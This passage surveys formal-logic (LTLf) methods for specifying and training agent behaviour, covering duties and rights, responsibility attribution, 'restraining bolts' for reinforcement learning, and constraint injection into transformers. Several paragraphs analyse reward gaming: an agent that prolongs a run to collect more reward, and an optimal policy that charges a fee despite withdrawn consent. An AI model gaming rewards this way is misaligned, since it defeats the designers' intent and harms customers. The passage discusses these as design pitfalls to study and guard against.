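Some requirements concern what the agent must remain able to do. *Act for Your Duties but Maintain Your Rights* separates duties, which the agent must fulfil, from rights, which it may choose to fulfil, and expresses both as LTLf formulas. A strategy respects a duty and a right if it guarantees the duty and if, after every prefix of the run, the agent still has a strategy that guarantees both.

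The paper's example is a robot in a circular hallway, with a duty to clean room A and a right to charge its battery fully. The robot can fulfil the duty by either of two routes, but only the route past the charging station preserves the right, because it leaves enough power after cleaning to get back to the station. If the robot takes the other route, it has too little power left to reach the station.

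The method solves two games. The first finds the winning region for the duty and the right together. The second finds a strategy that fulfills the duty without leaving this region. The same computation also produces a backup strategy for using the right, with little extra work. The problem remains 2EXPTIME-complete, even if new duties and rights arrive during the run.

LTLf can't express that something remains possible, so here the definition of a solution includes that requirement, and the formulas describe only the duty and the right.

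### Responsibility for an outcome

If no strategy guarantees the goal, a violation may not be the agent's fault. De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf*, define three kinds of causal responsibility for an outcome, which is itself an LTLf formula:

| Kind | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Active | The agent's strategy guarantees the outcome whatever the environment does, and the outcome was not inevitable |
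| Passive | The outcome occurs, and another strategy would have prevented it against the same environment strategy |
| Inexcusable passive | The outcome occurs, and the strategy that would have prevented it also avoids the outcome in every case where the agent's own strategy does |

One example is a robot that looks after a plant on a day when it might rain. Suppose the plant should get water exactly once. The robot waters it in the morning, and it rains in the evening. The robot is passively responsible for the excess, because the rain alone would have been enough. But it has an excuse, since leaving the watering to the rain would have failed on a dry day. If the plant should instead get water at least once, a robot that does nothing on a dry day has no excuse, because watering works in any weather.

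The definitions apply both before and after the run. Before the run, an agent anticipates responsibility if some possible environment would make it responsible. It anticipates inexcusable passive responsibility exactly when its strategy for avoiding the outcome isn't "best-effort", that is, when another strategy does at least as well against every environment and better against at least one.

De Giacomo and colleagues rely on the result that best-effort strategies always exist to conclude that an agent can always avoid inexcusable responsibility. But they also require every strategy to stop eventually, which conflicts with that result. If the customer might confirm at any time, waiting 11 steps for the confirmation is better than waiting 10, waiting 12 is better still, and so on, so no strategy that stops is best-effort. A known limit on the customer's response time removes the problem.

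After the run, it can be hard to tell what the environment would have done if the agent had acted differently. In the earlier example, the customer withdraws consent and hangs up before verification, so the agent can't delete the record. If the customer would have hung up anyway, the agent isn't responsible. But the log is also consistent with a customer who would have stayed on the line had the agent acted differently. Under the definition for recorded histories, one such possibility is enough to make the agent passively responsible. The algorithms also need the agent's strategy as a finite-state machine, which nobody has for a language model.

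### Rewards from formulas

In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that maximizes its expected total reward. It doesn't need a model of the environment. In *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2019) specify each reward as a pair of a formula φ and a number. The agent receives the number at each step where the run so far satisfies φ.

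Standard learning algorithms assume that a reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state, but rewards from formulas usually depend on earlier events too. For example, to reward a receipt only when the agent owes one, the learner needs a record of whether it charged a fee earlier. Adding the current state of the formula's automaton to the agent's own state provides this record. The automaton for G(p → F r) adds one fact, whether a receipt is outstanding. The reward then depends only on the extended state, and ordinary algorithms such as Q-learning work again. Each additional formula adds another automaton, so the number of extended states can grow quickly.

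The timing of the reward also matters. Suppose the agent receives 1 at each step where the run so far satisfies G(p → F r). The agent earns 4 on the good trace, {v}, {k}, {c}, {p}, {r, t}, because a receipt is outstanding at step 4. An agent that does nothing for five steps earns 5, and it can earn more by prolonging the run. To prevent this, the formula can include a proposition Done that is true only when the run is over, so that the agent receives the reward once. Even then, an idle agent earns as much as a helpful one unless there is also a reward for doing the task.

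### Restraining bolts

De Giacomo and colleagues use the term "restraining bolt", after the *Star Wars* device that limits what a droid can do, for a set of formulas and rewards added to an agent that has its own task. The agent and the bolt use different features of the world. For instance, a party robot tracks where the drinks, snacks and guests are, and earns rewards for deliveries. Its bolt has access to the guests' identities and ages and what each has received, and adds the rule that everyone gets exactly one drink and one snack, with no alcohol for minors.

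The bolt passes the agent only extra rewards and the current states of the bolt's automata. The robot never receives a guest's age, but it can learn by trial and error which deliveries earn the extra reward at each stage. Nobody has to work out how the robot's features relate to the bolt's, and the same bolt can be attached to different agents.

The paper's main theorem states that the agent can learn an optimal policy from its own features and the automaton states alone. The proof also assumes, though the paper doesn't say so, that the next values of the bolt's features don't depend on their current values once the agent's features, the automaton states and the action are known. This can fail in one of the paper's demonstrations, the video game Breakout, where the agent sees the ball and the paddle but not the bricks. The remaining bricks affect where the ball goes next, and the automaton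 needn't record every brick.

The four demonstrations do suggest that the method can work when the condition isn't strictly met:

| Setting | Rule from the bolt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Clear the columns of bricks from left to right | Learned by an agent that can shoot (5 minutes of training) and one that can only move the paddle (1 hour) |
| Sapientino, a children's robot game | Visit two or three cells of each of seven colours, with the colours in a fixed order | Learned in 3 minutes for two cells and 1 hour for three, by robots with different ways of moving |
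| Cocktail party | One drink and one snack for each of two guests, no alcohol for minors | Learned after about 1 minute |
| Minecraft | Ten tasks | The paper reports success but shows no results |

These results provide little evidence about reliability, because the researchers chose the time limits so that training would always find a policy that followed the rules. They also gave partial rewards for progress through the automaton.

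De Giacomo and colleagues don't guarantee that the agent follows the rules, either during training or afterwards. An optimal policy maximizes total reward, which may involve breaking a rule. If the cancellation agent gets a reward of 10 for charging a fee and 2 for respecting a withdrawal of consent, the optimal policy is to charge the fee. The designer of the restraining bolt therefore has to know roughly how large the agent's other rewards are.

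### Sparse rewards

If the reward arrives only when the whole formula is satisfied, an agent that explores at random may never receive it. A Sapientino robot that must make 21 visits in the right order is very unlikely to do so by chance. One remedy is to give partial rewards for getting closer to an accepting state, as in the bolt experiments. But an automaton's state can reveal little about the agent's progress. For example, G(c → X p) requires the fee to directly follow every cancellation, so an agent that complies throughout doesn't get a final verdict until the run ends.

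The method of Brindise and colleagues, which marks each part of a formula as true, false or open, gives the learner more detail. The formula above has five parts, so there are up to 243 combinations of marks at each step, compared with four states in the paper's automaton. They suggest rewarding the agent for reaching a chosen combination, or for behaviour whose record differs from those of earlier runs. Rewarding novelty alone would reward new ways of breaking a rule, so it needs a further condition. The record also grows with the length of the run, which could make learning harder. The paper, from April 2026, contains no learning experiments, so it's unclear whether the extra detail helps enough to make up for this.

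Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies*, avoid designing a reward for the formula. Their agents learn from recorded runs without trying anything out. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, learns to predict the next item in a sequence of states, actions and rewards. Training minimises

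α × (logic loss) + (1 − α) × (prediction error)

To compute the logic loss, the system samples complete runs from the model, estimates the probability that they satisfy the formula, and takes the negative logarithm of that estimate. An ordinary automaton only accepts or rejects a run, which doesn't show how to adjust the network. The system therefore uses one that assigns probabilities to its states, so that small changes in the network produce small changes in the loss.

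The experiments used two kinds of transformer on a small grid with walls, bombs and goal cells. Reaching a bomb or a goal ends the episode. The table shows averages over three training runs, where α = 0 means no logic loss.

| Model | Formula | α | Satisfied | Reached a goal | Hit a bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | G ¬bomb | 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| | | 0.6 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
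| | | 0.8 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| | G ¬bomb ∧ F goal | 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| | | 0.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | | 0.8 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Trajectory Transformer | G ¬bomb | 0 | 35.3% | 1.8% | 64.7% |
| | | 0.8 | 49.9% | 2.7% | 47.0% |
| | G ¬bomb ∧ F goal | 0 | 1.8% | 1.8% | 64.7% |
| | | 0.1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 65.0% |

With α = 0.6, the Decision Transformer always satisfied the prohibition but never reached a goal. Adding F goal to the formula didn't help at that setting, though the satisfaction rate then reflected the failure. With α = 0.8, the model reached a goal every time, even when the formula didn't require it, perhaps because it had learned to do so from the recorded runs. The improvement from complete failure to complete success is large, but it comes from one grid and a baseline that always hit a bomb. The Trajectory Transformer improved much less, and Ansarifard and colleagues don't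 know why.

### What rewards and formulas can rank

A training method has to compare imperfect policies, so it matters which rankings of policies a goal can express. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compare 17 formalisms for specifying objectives. They count one formalism as at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking that the other can. They include LTL on infinite traces, not LTLf, and use it to rank policies by their probability of satisfying a formula.

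If the environment and the policies are deterministic, each policy satisfies a formula with probability 0 or 1, so a single formula sorts policies into at most two groups. It can't rank three policies that ask the customer one, two and three questions, but a reward of −1 per question can. Policies also tie when all the available ones are certain to violate the formula, whereas a reward can still favour the least harmful one.

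A reward that depends only on the current step can't always capture a formula that relates two steps. Suppose the agent sends a confirmation and then a receipt, each in English or French, and both should be in the same language. If e means that the current message is in English, the formula is e ↔ X e. An English receipt must earn more than a French one after an English confirmation, but less after a French confirmation. No reward for the current step can do both if the state doesn't record the language of the confirmation.

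Adding the automaton's state to the reward function solves this by giving the function memory. On finite runs, the agent can receive 1 at the end if the automaton accepts and 0 otherwise. If later rewards are not discounted (made worth less), the expected reward equals the probability of satisfying the formula. A reward function with memory can therefore reproduce any ranking that a single LTLf formula gives.

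For infinite traces, however, Subramani and colleagues prove that LTL and reward machines, which are reward functions with a finite memory, can each express some tasks that the other can't. Discounting probably explains part of the difference. F r is true however late the receipt arrives, while a discounted reward for it shrinks towards zero with every step of delay.
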